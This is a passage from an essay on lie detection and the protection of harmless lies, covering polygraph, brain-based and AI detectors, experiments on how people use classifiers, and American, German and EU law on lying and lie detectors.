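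Each set began with an item that didn't count, followed by one detail of the theft and four neutral items. A participant scored two points if the crime detail drew the strongest skin response, and one point if it drew the second strongest. A score of five or more out of eight counted as guilty. If an innocent person's reactions came in random order, she would score that high about one time in ten. The test flagged two of 17 innocent participants, which is close to that rate, and caught 15 of 17 thieves. The examiner discarded the other five recordings, two of them from innocent people, after noticing signs such as deep breathing and finger movements.

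An eye-tracking version classified 37 of the 39 correctly, with no false accusations. But the researchers tried three kinds of software, and the other two classified only 64% and 74% correctly, so the best result may be partly due to luck.

A thief may not have noticed the details the examiner asks about, and an innocent suspect may have read them in a newspaper. Japanese police use the test about 5,000 times a year, which Honts and colleagues calculate is under 1% of the country's criminal cases. The test may also work less well on older people. In *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity*, Orthey, Tsuyama and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people aged 62 to 80. Measuring their breathing revealed what they knew no better than chance, and nine showed no skin response in at least one part of the test.

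### Looking at the brain

Examiners can also look for signs of recognition in the brain, for example by using electrodes on the scalp to detect the P300, a brain wave that follows something rare or meaningful. Kim, Cheon and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Electroencephalogram-Based Deception Detection in Concealed Information Test under Low Stimulus Heterogeneity*, reached 86.67% accuracy with software that had not previously processed recordings from the people it judged. But results vary widely. *Bi-GRU Based Deception Detection using EEG Signals (2025)* cites earlier work in which brain waves alone gave 58.71% accuracy. Many studies are also very small. *Neurophysiological Approaches to Lie Detection* describes one with ten participants that reached 81.9% accuracy.

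Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen to show which parts of the brain are active. According to *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*, an examiner could show a suspect the crime scene and look for signs that he recognizes it, or look for signs of conflict, on the theory that the truth comes to mind first and a liar has to suppress it. That theory fits someone inventing an alibi on the spot better than it fits the pianist's friend, if he has said "lovely" after every concert for twenty years and no longer has to think about it.

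### Machines that judge words, voices and faces

Software that analyses words, voices or faces is the kind of lie detector most likely to reach job interviews and dressing rooms, because it needs no electrodes and often no cooperation from the person being tested. Its results so far are mostly poor.

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave four large language models 700 written statements and transcripts, including hotel reviews, court testimony, opinions about friends and denials of cheating. The models judged each one under seven theories of deception, sometimes with passages from the research behind the theory. They were right in 54.6% of 39,200 judgments, about as often as people are, and the passages made no difference to their accuracy.

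The choice of theory had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on trust. Under a theory that liars avoid details anyone could check, the models judged 32% of statements true. Under a theory that people are usually honest, they judged 88% true. The theories mostly changed which mistakes the models made. (Two of the models, GPT-4o and Llama 3, were already old, so newer ones may do better.)

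Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judge recordings of people speaking. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports that in one experiment the model correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, so it mistook most truths for lies. On interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% with a realistic mix of liars and truth-tellers.

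The model judged far more statements true when people described their feelings about friends. It accepted 71.7% of those statements and was right 57.7% of the time. They are the closest in the research to praise for a concert, so a model of this kind might well have judged the pianist's friend truthful. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected? (2025)* suggests that language models may rely heavily on whether a claim is factually plausible, and most white lies are plausible.

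Software trained for the task does somewhat better. Bershadskyy, Dinges and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental economics for machine learning*, had people roll a die in front of one camera and report the number to an experimenter over video. Participants earned a euro for each point they reported, except a six earned nothing, so many had a reason to lie. Software that analysed their faces reached 67% accuracy. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, got the same accuracy from true and false written statements about people's weekend plans.

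| Method | Lies or liars caught | Truths or truthful people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison question polygraph (Honts and colleagues) | 88% | 16% |
| Concealed information test, polygraph (Celniak and colleagues) | 88% | 12% |
| Concealed information test, eye tracking (Celniak and colleagues) | 90% | 0% |
| Text classifier (von Schenk and colleagues) | 81% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one experiment (Higley) | 86% | 81% |

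All five methods catch most liars, and they differ mainly in how many truthful people they flag. A bad detector therefore threatens sincere compliments as well as false ones. If the text classifier made as many mistakes about compliments as about weekend plans, it would flag the friend's praise nearly half the time even if he had loved the concert.

### What people do with a lie detector

Von Schenk and colleagues also studied what people do when they have a lie detector. Each writer had produced one true statement and one false one, and could earn a £2 bonus if a reader believed the false one. The researchers then recruited 2,040 judges, who each read one statement and earned 50p if they correctly decided whether it was true. The judges knew that half of the statements were false, and that accusing a writer of lying could cost the writer the bonus.

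The researchers divided the judges into four equal groups. One group had no classifier, one saw the classifier's verdict automatically, and one could buy the verdict for 5p. The fourth group could also ask to buy it, but the researchers refused every request and returned the money.

| Group | Judges who accused the writer | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 19% | 46% |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 30% | 56% |
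| Verdict for sale | 32% | 51% |
| Verdict for sale, but every request refused | 23% | 48% |

Without the classifier, judges made few accusations, even though half the statements were lies. When judges could buy its verdict, about a third did, and 58% of those buyers accused the writer. When the classifier flagged a statement as a lie, 85% of buyers accused the writer, compared with only 40% of judges who saw that verdict without asking for it.

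The buyers don't seem to have been unusually suspicious. Judges who asked for a verdict and didn't get one made accusations 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who never asked, and the difference was not statistically significant. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a classifier lets people shift responsibility for an accusation onto the machine. They also found that people were more eager to use it if they thought it outperformed humans.

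Letting one group buy a classifier's verdicts led it to make many more accusations than the group without a classifier, but only 51% of its accusations overall were correct, which is no better than chance.

These were trivial lies, and the judges were strangers with no friendship to lose. The pianist would probably hesitate longer before checking her friend's praise, but the experiment suggests she would be likely to trust the result if she did. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments (2025)* reports that people can also make the opposite mistake and wrongly reject a machine's judgment. The judges who saw verdicts they hadn't asked for behaved similarly.

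### Why better detection might lead to more lies

*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Ederer and Min, 2022) shows mathematically that a speaker may lie more when lies become easier to detect. In its example, politicians always want war, but voters want only justified wars. Suppose the voters will support a war if there is at least a 50% chance that it is justified. Out of 90 possible wars, 30 are justified, and only the politicians know which.

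Without lie detection, the politicians' best strategy is to call all 30 justified wars justified and to lie by saying the same of 30 of the 60 unjustified ones. Voters then know that the claim is true half the time, which is just enough to win their support.

Suppose that fact-checkers expose a quarter of all lies. If the politicians still told 30 lies, voters would have more reason than they need to believe any claim the fact-checkers had not exposed. The politicians can therefore lie about 40 unjustified wars. The fact-checkers expose ten of these lies, the other 30 succeed, and the country fights as many unjustified wars as before. With these numbers, voters benefit only when fact-checkers catch more than half of all lies.

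The politicians could also get around a lie detector by staying silent. They could admit the truth about 30 unjustified wars and say nothing about the other 60. Voters would then treat silence as they had treated the claim, and even a perfect detector would find no lies. This works only if voters trust the politicians to make the 30 admissions.

In the model, speakers commit in advance to how often they will lie, and if exposed they lose only the voters' support for that war. Ederer and Min show that the result still holds if the commitment is somewhat unreliable. But they also cite work by Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas in which speakers make no commitment and detection does reduce lying. A car seller who would go to prison for fraud has a further reason to stop lying. The model is more worrying for politicians and advertisers, who can often repeat an exposed claim with little penalty.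 If it describes them well, a weak detector does little to help the people they deceive, though it would still expose the pianist's friend.

### Making a detector selective

None of these techniques detects why someone is lying, so anyone who wants to protect harmless lies has to control how people use the techniques.

The simplest way to protect harmless lies is to limit the questions. If an examiner may ask someone selling a car only whether he knows of a fault in the brakes, his other secrets are fairly safe. But a narrow question can still expose a kind lie. Suppose a bank asks its clerks whether they know who took some missing cash, and one says no to protect a frightened colleague who has already put it back. The question is reasonable, and an accurate detector would expose her lie.

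The comparison question test is also hard to limit to the matter under investigation, because the examiner has to ask about other misdeeds. The examiner usually collects material for these questions in an interview beforehand, so a robbery suspect may end up discussing what he once took from the office.

The concealed information test is much more selective because it requires a specific fact that a guilty person would recognise and an innocent one would not. The friend's opinion of the concert isn't such a fact, and neither is the applicant's pregnancy, since women who aren't pregnant also recognise pictures of pregnancy tests and cots. In its usual form, the test suits crimes that investigators already know about and is little use for prying into someone's feelings.

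This selectivity has two drawbacks. First, the test doesn't do much to prevent fraud. A buyer could use it to show that the seller recognised the exact part that was leaking, but only after a mechanic had found the leak, and by then she would already know not to buy the car.

The second drawback is worse for people with secrets. The test can reveal a secret even if the person tells no lies, and an examiner who doesn't know the answer can try every possibility, as the armed men do with the rooms of the house. So the test that best protects kind lies is also one of the most effective at getting information from people who stay silent.

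Another option is to limit where people use detectors, as Sam Harris proposes with his zones of candour. There is also a technical reason for such limits, because a detector's results in one setting can be a poor guide to its results in another. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged far too many people under interrogation to be lying, but tended to accept people's opinions of their friends as true. Von Schenk and colleagues point out that developers could test an algorithm and have it certified for a specific purpose. Certification for insurance claims would then not cover an argument between friends, though the insurer's staff might still use the detector outside work.

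### A machine that judged motives

Researchers have begun to look for the motives behind lies. Kim and Kim (2021), in *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies*, scanned people telling lies that benefited both the liar and someone else. The friend's lie is arguably one of these, since it pleases the pianist and saves the friend an awkward conversation. The researchers compared patterns of activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, during these lies with the patterns during purely selfish and purely altruistic ones. They treated a closer match with the selfish pattern as a sign of a more selfish motive.

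This method falls well short of detecting motives. Nobody had an independent record of what each liar wanted, so it is hard to know how often the method was right. Better training data might help. Bershadskyy and colleagues propose using economic experiments to produce examples of different types of lie, which developers could then label separately.

If such a machine worked and sounded an alarm only for malicious lies, it would protect the friend surprisingly well. If no alarm sounded, the pianist would know only that he was either sincere or being kind, roughly what she knew before. She could use the same machine to check whether a car seller was lying maliciously.

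But a machine that could distinguish selfish lies from altruistic ones still couldn't identify malicious lies. The applicant and the car seller both lie for their own benefit. Their lies differ in what the employer and the buyer are entitled to know, which no scan of the liar's brain could determine. Some altruistic lies are also malicious, such as when an employee cheats a customer to help the company. A machine that ignored altruistic lies would miss the employee's lie and expose the applicant's.

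A detector that spared harmless lies would also have to collect more information than an ordinary one. To spare the friend, it would have to establish that he disliked the concert and why he was hiding this from the pianist. If it reported everything it found, the pianist might learn that he had mostly wanted to get home. A device that only sounded an alarm and kept no records would reveal less. Nita Farahany, who allows limited access to the mind for a legitimate purpose, might accept such a device for certain uses. Paul Root Wolpe would presumably reject any version that scanned the brain without consent, however little it reported.

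The machine's owner would also decide what sets off the alarm. The pianist might welcome a setting that ignored kind lies, but the armed men would turn that setting off because they don't care why the householder is lying.

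## What the law protects: liars from punishment, and people from lie detectors

Laws won't restrain the armed men, but they can restrain employers, police forces and the companies that sell lie detectors. Courts in the United States and Germany have also recognised rights to tell certain lies. But in the American case that protects lying most strongly, the judges spared the liar from punishment partly because other people were free to expose him. That reasoning makes it harder for opponents of lie detection to ask judges to enforce a right against exposure.

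### A false claim to a medal

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a Californian water board, introduced himself at a public meeting as a retired marine who had received the Congressional Medal of Honor, the highest American military award for valour. He had never served in the armed forces. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005, which made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration. He pleaded guilty but appealed, arguing that the Act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

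A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed with him, and in 2011 the court declined to rehear the case. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski defended that outcome in *USA v. Xavier Alvarez* (2011). He argued that if false statements of fact had no constitutional protection, the government could make everyday lies a crime, and he listed about thirty examples. People lie to protect their privacy ("No, I don't live around here"), to prevent grief ("The doc says you're getting better") and to set up a surprise party ("I need help moving the piano"). He also included a less innocent lie, "He has a boyfriend", told to get rid of a rival.

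Kozinski would protect all of these lies, even those that are despicable or do more harm than good, because he thought personal autonomy includes choosing when to tell the truth about oneself and when to deceive. This is close to Waldron's right to do wrong. Kozinski was arguing against punishment by the state, and he didn't extend the argument to detection. He remarked that people often disbelieve or discover lies, "and that too is part of the pull and tug of social intercourse."

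Kozinski asked how anyone could develop a reputation as a straight shooter if lying were not an option. If everyone carried an accurate lie detector, the same problem would arise, since a friend who can't get away with flattery earns little credit for being frank. But Kozinski was worried about prosecutors, and he wanted to leave these matters "in private hands", which would include the pianist's.

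Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain, whose dissent six colleagues joined, replied that "the right to lie is not a fundamental right under the Constitution."

In 2012 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Stolen Valor Act by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the six, held that the government may restrict speech because of its content only in a few historic categories, such as fraud, defamation and incitement. A statement doesn't fall into one of these categories just because it is false. Perjury is a crime because it threatens the integrity of court judgments, and fraud because it gets the liar something valuable. The Act covered a false claim made anywhere, to anyone, whether or not the speaker stood to gain. Kennedy feared that a government with the power to punish such claims could draw up a list of subjects on which lying was a crime.

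He also asked whether the ban was necessary to protect the medal's honour, and concluded that it was not, because exposing liars would be enough: "The remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true." People thought Alvarez was a phony before the FBI investigated him. Once the lie became public, the press reported it, strangers ridiculed him online, and a fellow board member called for his resignation.

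This reasoning makes it harder to derive a claim against lie detection from a right to lie, but it doesn't settle whether people may use lie-detecting machines. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result but not with all of Kennedy's reasoning, suggested a public register of awards. Checking a claim about a medal against military records doesn't reveal the liar's private thoughts, so a judge could approve of the register and still object to giving Alvarez a polygraph test.

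Breyer's opinion, which Justice Elena Kagan joined, comes closest to the usual defence of harmless lies. He noted that false statements can prevent embarrassment, protect privacy, shield a person from prejudice, comfort the sick or preserve a child's innocence. He weighed the Act's damage to speech against its purpose, and thought Congress could protect the medal with a narrower law, such as one requiring proof of specific harm. The three dissenters saw no value in the lies the Act covered, and thought banning them would not discourage valuable speech.

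Congress did replace the Act with a narrower one, which covers only fraudulent claims made to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit, according to *United States v. Alvarez*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University. If legislators applied this rule to lies in general, it would separate the friend at the concert from the car seller, but it would be bad for the job applicant. Kennedy's opinion doesn't help her either, because it includes offers of employment among the valuable things that the government may stop people from obtaining by false claims. His reasoning therefore protects a man who boasts about a medal better than a pregnant woman who is trying to avoid discrimination.

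### A false "no" to federal agents

The U.S. Supreme Court had already declined to protect a much smaller lie in *Brogan v. United States* (1998). James Brogan, a union officer, had taken cash from a real estate company whose workers his union represented. Federal agents visited him at home in 1993, and he agreed to answer some questions. When they asked whether he had received any cash or gifts from the company, he said "no". The agents then told him that they had found company records showing otherwise and that lying to them was a crime, but he didn't change his answer.

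A federal statute punished knowingly false statements in matters within a federal agency's jurisdiction with up to five years in prison. Many appeals courts had made an exception, called the "exculpatory no", for people who simply denied their guilt. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected this exception because the statute covered "any" false statement, including a simple "no". He also argued that a false denial does harm, since an investigation exists to uncover the truth. He added that it wouldn't matter whether the agents believed the lie, because it would be strange for a liar's guilt to depend on how gullible the investigator was.

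Brogan's lie could hardly have deceived the agents, who had already seen the records. He was both exposed and punished, whereas Kennedy later treated exposing Alvarez as an alternative to punishing him.

Brogan also argued that a cornered suspect faces a cruel choice between confessing, keeping silent and lying. Scalia answered that the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination lets a suspect keep silent but doesn't confer "a privilege to lie", even when prosecutors can use the silence as evidence. He added that an innocent person never faces this choice.

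That last point overlooks a difficult case. Suppose agents ask an innocent man where he was on the night of a theft, and he was with a lover. Telling the truth would expose the affair, and refusing to answer would make him look like a thief. If he says he was at home, he may be committing a federal crime to hide something that is none of the government's business. Scalia could fairly answer that investigators can't rule people out if everyone with a secret is free to invent an alibi.

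### The applicant's right to lie in Germany

German labour courts side with the applicant. *Frage nach Schwangerschaft bei der Einstellung unzulässig* (1992), a judgment of the Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's highest labour court, concerned a woman who started an office job in September 1991 and was due to give birth the following January. The company tried to rescind her contract for deceit, saying that it had asked her beforehand whether she was pregnant and that she had answered falsely.

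The judges accepted that she had deceived the company, but held that this wasn't unlawful because the company's question was itself unlawful. They reasoned that an employer asks about pregnancy to avoid hiring a pregnant woman, which is sex discrimination. In 1986 the same court had allowed the question when only women were applying, since no man could then benefit from the answer. It gave up this distinction after the European Court of Justice ruled in 1990 that an employer may not reject a suitable applicant for being pregnant, even if no man has applied and her absence will cost money. The German judges added that letting employers rescind the contract afterwards would defeat the purpose of a law meant to give women equal access to work.

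Teaching notes from Universität Trier describe this as a right to lie that resembles self-defence, which is nearly Schopenhauer's view. The lawyer Horst-Walter Bodenbach thinks the applicant's only option is an outright lie, since most employers would take silence as a yes. Scalia knew that silence could count against a suspect and still refused to excuse the lie. The two positions are compatible if the right to lie depends on whether the questioner has a right to ask, since federal agents may investigate illegal payments but an employer may not screen out pregnant women.

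The 1992 judgment left room for an exception for jobs a pregnant woman couldn't do at all, such as dancing. A 2003 ruling went further in favour of pregnant applicants. According to guidance from TU Dresden, asking about pregnancy is unlawful even when maternity law forbids a pregnant woman to start the work straight away. German law also lets people conceal some past wrongs. In *Anfechtung* (2014), the Bundesarbeitsgericht held that applicants asked generally about their criminal record need not mention convictions deleted from the federal register, even if they want to work in a prison.

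This protection does not cover applicants who lie in answer to a lawful question. According to the legal publisher Haufe, the employer may then rescind the contract if the lie concerned more than a side issue and led to the hiring. Rescission ends the job at once, without the usual protection against dismissal.

The applicant's right to lie does little to protect her if the employer can detect the lie during the interview. Once he has signed the contract, he can't get out of it because he discovers she is pregnant. But if a machine exposes her lie before he signs, he can hire someone else and give another reason, and she may never be able to prove discrimination. She therefore also needs a claim against detection, which the judgment on her lie doesn't give her.

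The labour lawyer Gregor Thüsing treats an interview question as data collection, so employers may ask only what data-protection law allows them to find out. A scan that revealed whether a job applicant was pregnant would collect the same information as asking her, and should be unlawful for the same reason. On this approach, her liberty to lie and her claim against detection both come from a limit on what the employer may learn, and neither depends on the other.

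### Lie detectors at work

The main American limit on lie detection, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, protects workers whether or not they lie. It stopped most private employers from requiring polygraph tests or using their results. By the 1980s examiners were testing more than two million Americans a year, according to *A Mental Trespass?* (Sen, Haut and colleagues, 2021). The law professor Henry Greely, in *Neuroscience-Based Lie Detection*, recalls facing a polygraph test at twenty-one when he applied to tend bar at a pizza parlour.

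Sen and colleagues connect the Act with the many people who lost jobs or job offers after polygraph examiners wrongly accused them of dishonesty. On that account, the Act was passed because the tests were inaccurate and coercive, since most applicants had little choice but to take them. The Act gives the same protection to an applicant who lies about being pregnant as to one who lies about having stolen from his last employer.

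The Act's exemptions are harder to justify by the inaccuracy of lie detectors. The Act doesn't cover governments, so it didn't prevent the recent polygraph tests of FBI staff and the military's Joint Staff. It also exempts some contractors in national security and criminal investigation. Yet Greely notes that in 2003 the National Academy of Sciences advised against using polygraphs to screen personnel. Congress evidently decided that governments' need to find spies and leakers outweighed the harm of false accusations. Other private employers may use polygraphs in some investigations, such as after a theft, if they respect certain rights of the employee. Even then, they may not use other kinds of lie detector.

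The company No Lie MRI has argued that the Act doesn't apply to its brain scans because they measure the central nervous system directly. Greely calls this argument frivolous because the Act defines lie detectors broadly, but Sen and colleagues take the possible loophole more seriously and want Congress to close it. The Act covers only employment, and although some states also restrict lie detection in insurance claims, welfare applications or credit reports, none of these rules would stop the pianist from testing her friend.

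### Courts and police

American courts have mostly excluded polygraph results since 1923, chiefly because nobody has shown that the test is reliable enough. New Mexico's courts, however, usually admit them. Some judges have given reasons that would apply even to an accurate machine. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), an airman who had failed a drug test wanted to tell the court-martial that he had passed a polygraph. The Supreme Court upheld the military's ban on such evidence, and four justices added that even a very reliable lie detector would take over the jury's job of deciding whom to believe. Canada excludes polygraph evidence under an old rule that stops witnesses from bolstering their own word. Oregon's highest court worried about treating people as "electrochemical systems" for a machine to certify as truthful or not.

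Oregon's reason concerns dignity, and the others concern how a trial should be run. None of them protects a permissible lie, which is unsurprising, because witnesses have sworn to tell the truth.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and Sen and colleagues consider whether secretly analysing a suspect's face during police questioning would count as one. The Supreme Court has let police search rubbish left on the kerb without a warrant, but has required one to scan a house with a thermal camera. One factor in these cases has been whether the public can get the same equipment. If everyone had a lie-detecting app, police could argue that they needed no warrant to use it. So people who fear government testing have a reason to care about private use too.

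Sen and colleagues also doubt that the Fifth Amendment would stop the police, since courts already let them compel suspects to give blood and fingerprints. They may be too pessimistic. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), which allowed a compulsory blood test, the Supreme Court remarked that a lie detector test may be a way of getting testimony. If so, a suspect could refuse the test just as he can refuse to answer. And if silence is the honest alternative to lying, as Scalia told Brogan, the police shouldn't be able to use a sensor to get around it.

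### Emotions and neural data

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads the ban as covering job interviews. The Act's preamble cites doubts about the science, differences in how people express emotion, and the imbalance of power between employers and workers. These reasons are much like those for the American polygraph statute, but with more emphasis on intrusion.

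The ban would cover a lie detector that inferred nervousness from an applicant's voice. It may not cover one that was said to detect disbelief without inferring any emotion. The ban also concerns biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it probably would not cover software that judged only the wording of a written answer.

Police forces and border authorities get more freedom. The Act classes AI polygraphs and similar tools as high-risk when these authorities use them, so developers must meet standards for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The high-risk rules would make an interrogator's detector more reliable, which would help truthful suspects but would not protect people who tell permissible lies.

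Privacy is the main reason behind recent laws on neural data. In 2024 Colorado and California added measurements of the nervous system to the sensitive information that their consumer privacy laws protect, and Montana and Connecticut passed laws on neural data in 2025. Colorado's and California's definitions include the peripheral nervous system, so they avoid the gap in Wolpe's proposal, which protects only what is inside the skull. But California's definition leaves out anything inferred from non-neural information, such as a video of someone's face. These laws also mainly regulate companies that handle personal data, and they don't stop a police interrogation.

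Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. He had bought and used the headset himself, and nobody had accused him of lying.

### Approval before sale

Greely wants regulators to treat lie detectors like new medicines, banning the use of any brain-based detector outside research until its developer has proved it safe and effective. When he made this argument, two American companies were already selling lie detection by brain scan, based on about a dozen published studies that no other laboratory had replicated. He would include the polygraph if he could, but thinks it is too well established for a ban to be politically feasible.

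Greely's only reason is inaccuracy. He argues that a detector that doesn't work does only harm, because it condemns honest people and clears villains. This argument avoids any dispute about a right to lie, since even someone who thinks all lying is wrong should want to keep bad detectors off the market. But it gives no protection against a detector that works. Greely acknowledges this, and says an effective detector would force society to decide case by case where people may use it.

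Approval could still indirectly protect some lies told out of kindness, depending on how regulators define "effective". Greely points out that volunteers who lie on instruction in a scanner are very different from a dinner guest praising an overcooked dish. If regulators approved a machine only for the settings in which developers had tested it, a company with good results on theft suspects couldn't advertise it for use on dinner guests. The company would need separate evidence that the machine could detect insincere compliments, which it might never bother to collect.

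### A law against mental trespass

Sen and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Rochester, are unusual in defending a legal limit on lie detection partly to protect some lies. They believe people have a right to tell non-malicious lies because these are often altruistic or protect someone. They think unrestricted lie detection would prevent such lies, and that this harm would outweigh the benefit of detecting malicious ones.

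They distinguish two uses of lie detection. *Truth metering* measures how far a person believes a statement she intentionally made. *Thought exposing* reveals her thoughts without her consent. If you ask a man the time and a device checks whether he answered honestly, that is truth metering. If the device also measures how angry he sounds, that is thought exposing, because he made no statement about his anger. Both definitions cover only devices that are clearly more accurate than people.

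The proposed Mental Trespass Act would ban thought exposing without consent. It would allow truth metering in public places unless a reasonable person would find the particular use offensive. It would also extend the polygraph statute to cover both techniques at work, including methods that need no physical contact.

The proposal is poorly suited to protecting the right to lie. A lie is an intentional statement, so the technique that catches liars is truth metering, which Sen and colleagues would regulate less strictly than thought exposing. Their ban on thought exposing protects something worthwhile, but it mainly helps people who have said nothing about the matter and so haven't lied, such as a householder who stays silent while a machine reads his reactions.

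The distinction also fails for yes-or-no questions. If the applicant says she isn't pregnant and a truth meter shows that she doesn't believe it, the employer learns the same thing a thought-exposing device would have revealed. Sen and colleagues' proposal would protect her only through its separate rule for workplaces. A woman whose neighbour asked the same question in the street would have to rely on the test of what a reasonable person finds offensive. That test could protect many white lies, but Sen and colleagues don't apply it to any. Their examples of acceptable uses are finding one's way in a foreign environment and dealing fairly with children, who also tell kind and self-protective lies.

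The definitions would also leave out a gadget that did no better than guessing, because they require accuracy. People could go on using it to make false accusations. Greely's rule would block that gadget but allow an accurate one, which suggests that a legislature worried about both kinds would need both rules.

Sen and colleagues surveyed people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and chose participants to match US demographics. Of the 129 whose answers they kept, 69 (53%) opposed letting people use these technologies on someone without consent, 33 were in favour and 27 were neutral.

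The participants mainly considered consent and accuracy. These concerns support requiring permission and good evidence that a lie detector works before anyone uses it, and they match the reasons behind most existing laws. They don't show that the participants wanted to protect lies, since someone who never lies could also object to a secret test. Sen and colleagues say they believe that exposing harmless lies would do more harm than catching malicious ones would do good, but they don't estimate either effect, and the survey doesn't support the claim.

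## When the harm of exposing harmless lies justifies a restriction

Sen and colleagues may be right that the harm of exposing harmless lies would outweigh the good of catching malicious ones. To find out, someone would have to count the lies of each kind that a detector exposed and judge how much each one mattered. Nobody has the data to do this for a whole society, but an example with invented numbers can show what a person has to believe to agree with Sen and colleagues.

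### Counting what a detector exposes

Suppose people use a lie detector on 1,000 answers. It catches some malicious lies, and each catch does a certain amount of good, G. It also exposes some harmless lies, each at a cost of B, and wrongly flags some truthful people, each at a cost of F. The detector does more good than harm if:

**malicious lies caught × G > harmless lies exposed × B + truthful people flagged × F**

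Suppose the detector flags 80% of lies, whatever their purpose, and 10% of true answers. In the first case, people use it for general questioning of neighbours, colleagues and relatives. Of 1,000 answers, 20 are malicious lies, 180 are harmless lies and 800 are true. In the second case, a bank uses it on loan applicants. Of their 1,000 answers, 100 are malicious lies, 20 are harmless lies and 880 are true. One of the harmless liars might say she took last spring off to travel, when in fact she was recovering from a miscarriage.

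| | General questioning | Loan applications |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious lies caught | 16 of 20 | 80 of 100 |
| Harmless lies exposed | 144 of 180 | 16 of 20 |
| Truthful people wrongly flagged | 80 of 800 | 88 of 880 |
| G must exceed (if B and F are 1) | 14 | 1.3 |
| The same with a perfect detector | 9 | 0.2 |

If B and F are both 1, general questioning does 224 units of harm (144 + 80) and catches 16 malicious lies. It does more good than harm only if the good of catching one malicious lie is more than 14 times the harm of exposing one harmless lie. For the bank, 1.3 times is enough, and most loan frauds would easily meet that threshold.

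A perfect detector flags no truthful people, so F drops out of the calculation. That removes almost all of the objection to testing loan applicants, but for general questioning the break-even figure falls only from 14 to 9. It stays that high because people tell nine harmless lies for every malicious one, and a detector that can't distinguish the two kinds will expose them in that ratio however accurate it is.

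These results depend heavily on B. Someone who thinks exposing a white lie is a tenth as harmful as a false accusation would set B at 0.1. The break-even figure for general questioning is then 5.9, or 0.9 with a perfect detector, so for this person better accuracy does remove most of the objection. But B is an average, and a few very harmful cases can account for most of it. If one of the 180 harmless lies is told to hide a fugitive, and exposing it does 1,000 units of harm, G has to exceed about 56 even if B is 0.1 for all the others. A few cases can also account for most of G, since one of the 20 malicious lies could be a murderer's false alibi.

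F may also be well above 1. The researcher Jo Ann Oravec points out in Discover's *How Accurate Are Lie Detectors and Should We Use Them?* that people whom a test wrongly labels as liars have to prove their innocence, possibly by taking another unreliable test. If F were 10, the bank's figure would rise from 1.3 to 11.2, though a perfect detector would still bring it down to 0.2.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, uses a simpler version of this count. Its "false positive index" is the number of truthful people a test flags for each deceptive person it catches. The index depends far more on how common deception is than on how accurate the test is. Suppose 20 of an agency's 10,000 employees are serious security violators. A test better than any existing polygraph, set to catch 16 of them, would also flag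 about 1,600 loyal employees, or 100 for each violator caught. The figures of 14 and 1.3 extend this index by also counting the harmless liars.

The National Research Council was willing to count errors but not to judge how much each kind matters. It saw no scientific basis for comparing, for example, morale at a weapons laboratory with a slightly better chance of catching a spy. That is a good reason not to treat any value of G as a scientific finding. The count is more useful for showing where people disagree. Two people who accept the same figures for general questioning may still differ over whether catching a typical malicious lie is worth exposing nine harmless ones.

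### Lies caught anyway, lies missed and lies never told

The count credits the detector with every malicious lie it flags, including those somebody would have caught without it. If the bank's ordinary checks of payslips and tax records would have found 60 of the 80 frauds, the detector adds only 20. The harm stays the same, so the break-even figure rises from 1.3 to 5.2. The National Research Council found no study that directly measured how much a polygraph adds to background checks and other sources of information.

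The count also leaves out what happens when a liar passes. Security officials in several American agencies told the council that people widely regard an employee who passes a polygraph as cleared. The council thought this dangerous. It calculated that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years, would probably have passed three tests of the kind the bureau was then giving. A bank that relaxed its other checks because it had a detector could lose more to the 20 fraudsters who passed than it would have lost without the detector.

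Deterrence is the most important omission, because a detector can prevent lies as well as catch them. But deterrence can't change the result much in general questioning, because there are only 20 malicious lies to prevent. Even if the detector deterred all 20 malicious liars and no harmless ones, G would still have to exceed about 11.

Deterrence can have a much larger effect when people who are never tested still face the threat of a test. Suppose the bank announces that it will test one application in ten at random, and half of the 100 fraudsters decide to tell the truth. The bank prevents 50 frauds and catches about four more. It exposes or wrongly flags only about 11 other applicants, so the break-even figure falls to 0.2 with the same imperfect machine.

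It is unclear whether real people would react like this. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably deters some people, but was struck by how little evidence there was about when it does. Employees would have less to fear, for example, if they knew that nobody ever failed. *Lie Against AI* (Bershadskyy, Dinges and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which sellers could profit by misreporting what they knew. Buyers were bad at spotting the lies over video, yet few used the tools they were offered for finding out the truth, including a lie-detection algorithm. Sellers who expect this have little reason to become honest.

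Detectors would also deter people from telling harmless lies, and a count of flagged lies would miss some of the resulting harm. A householder who knows that the armed men have a detector may turn the fugitive away at the door. The householder has told no lie to flag, but the fugitive is just as likely to die as if a lie had been detected.

### Why some people would refuse to add these up

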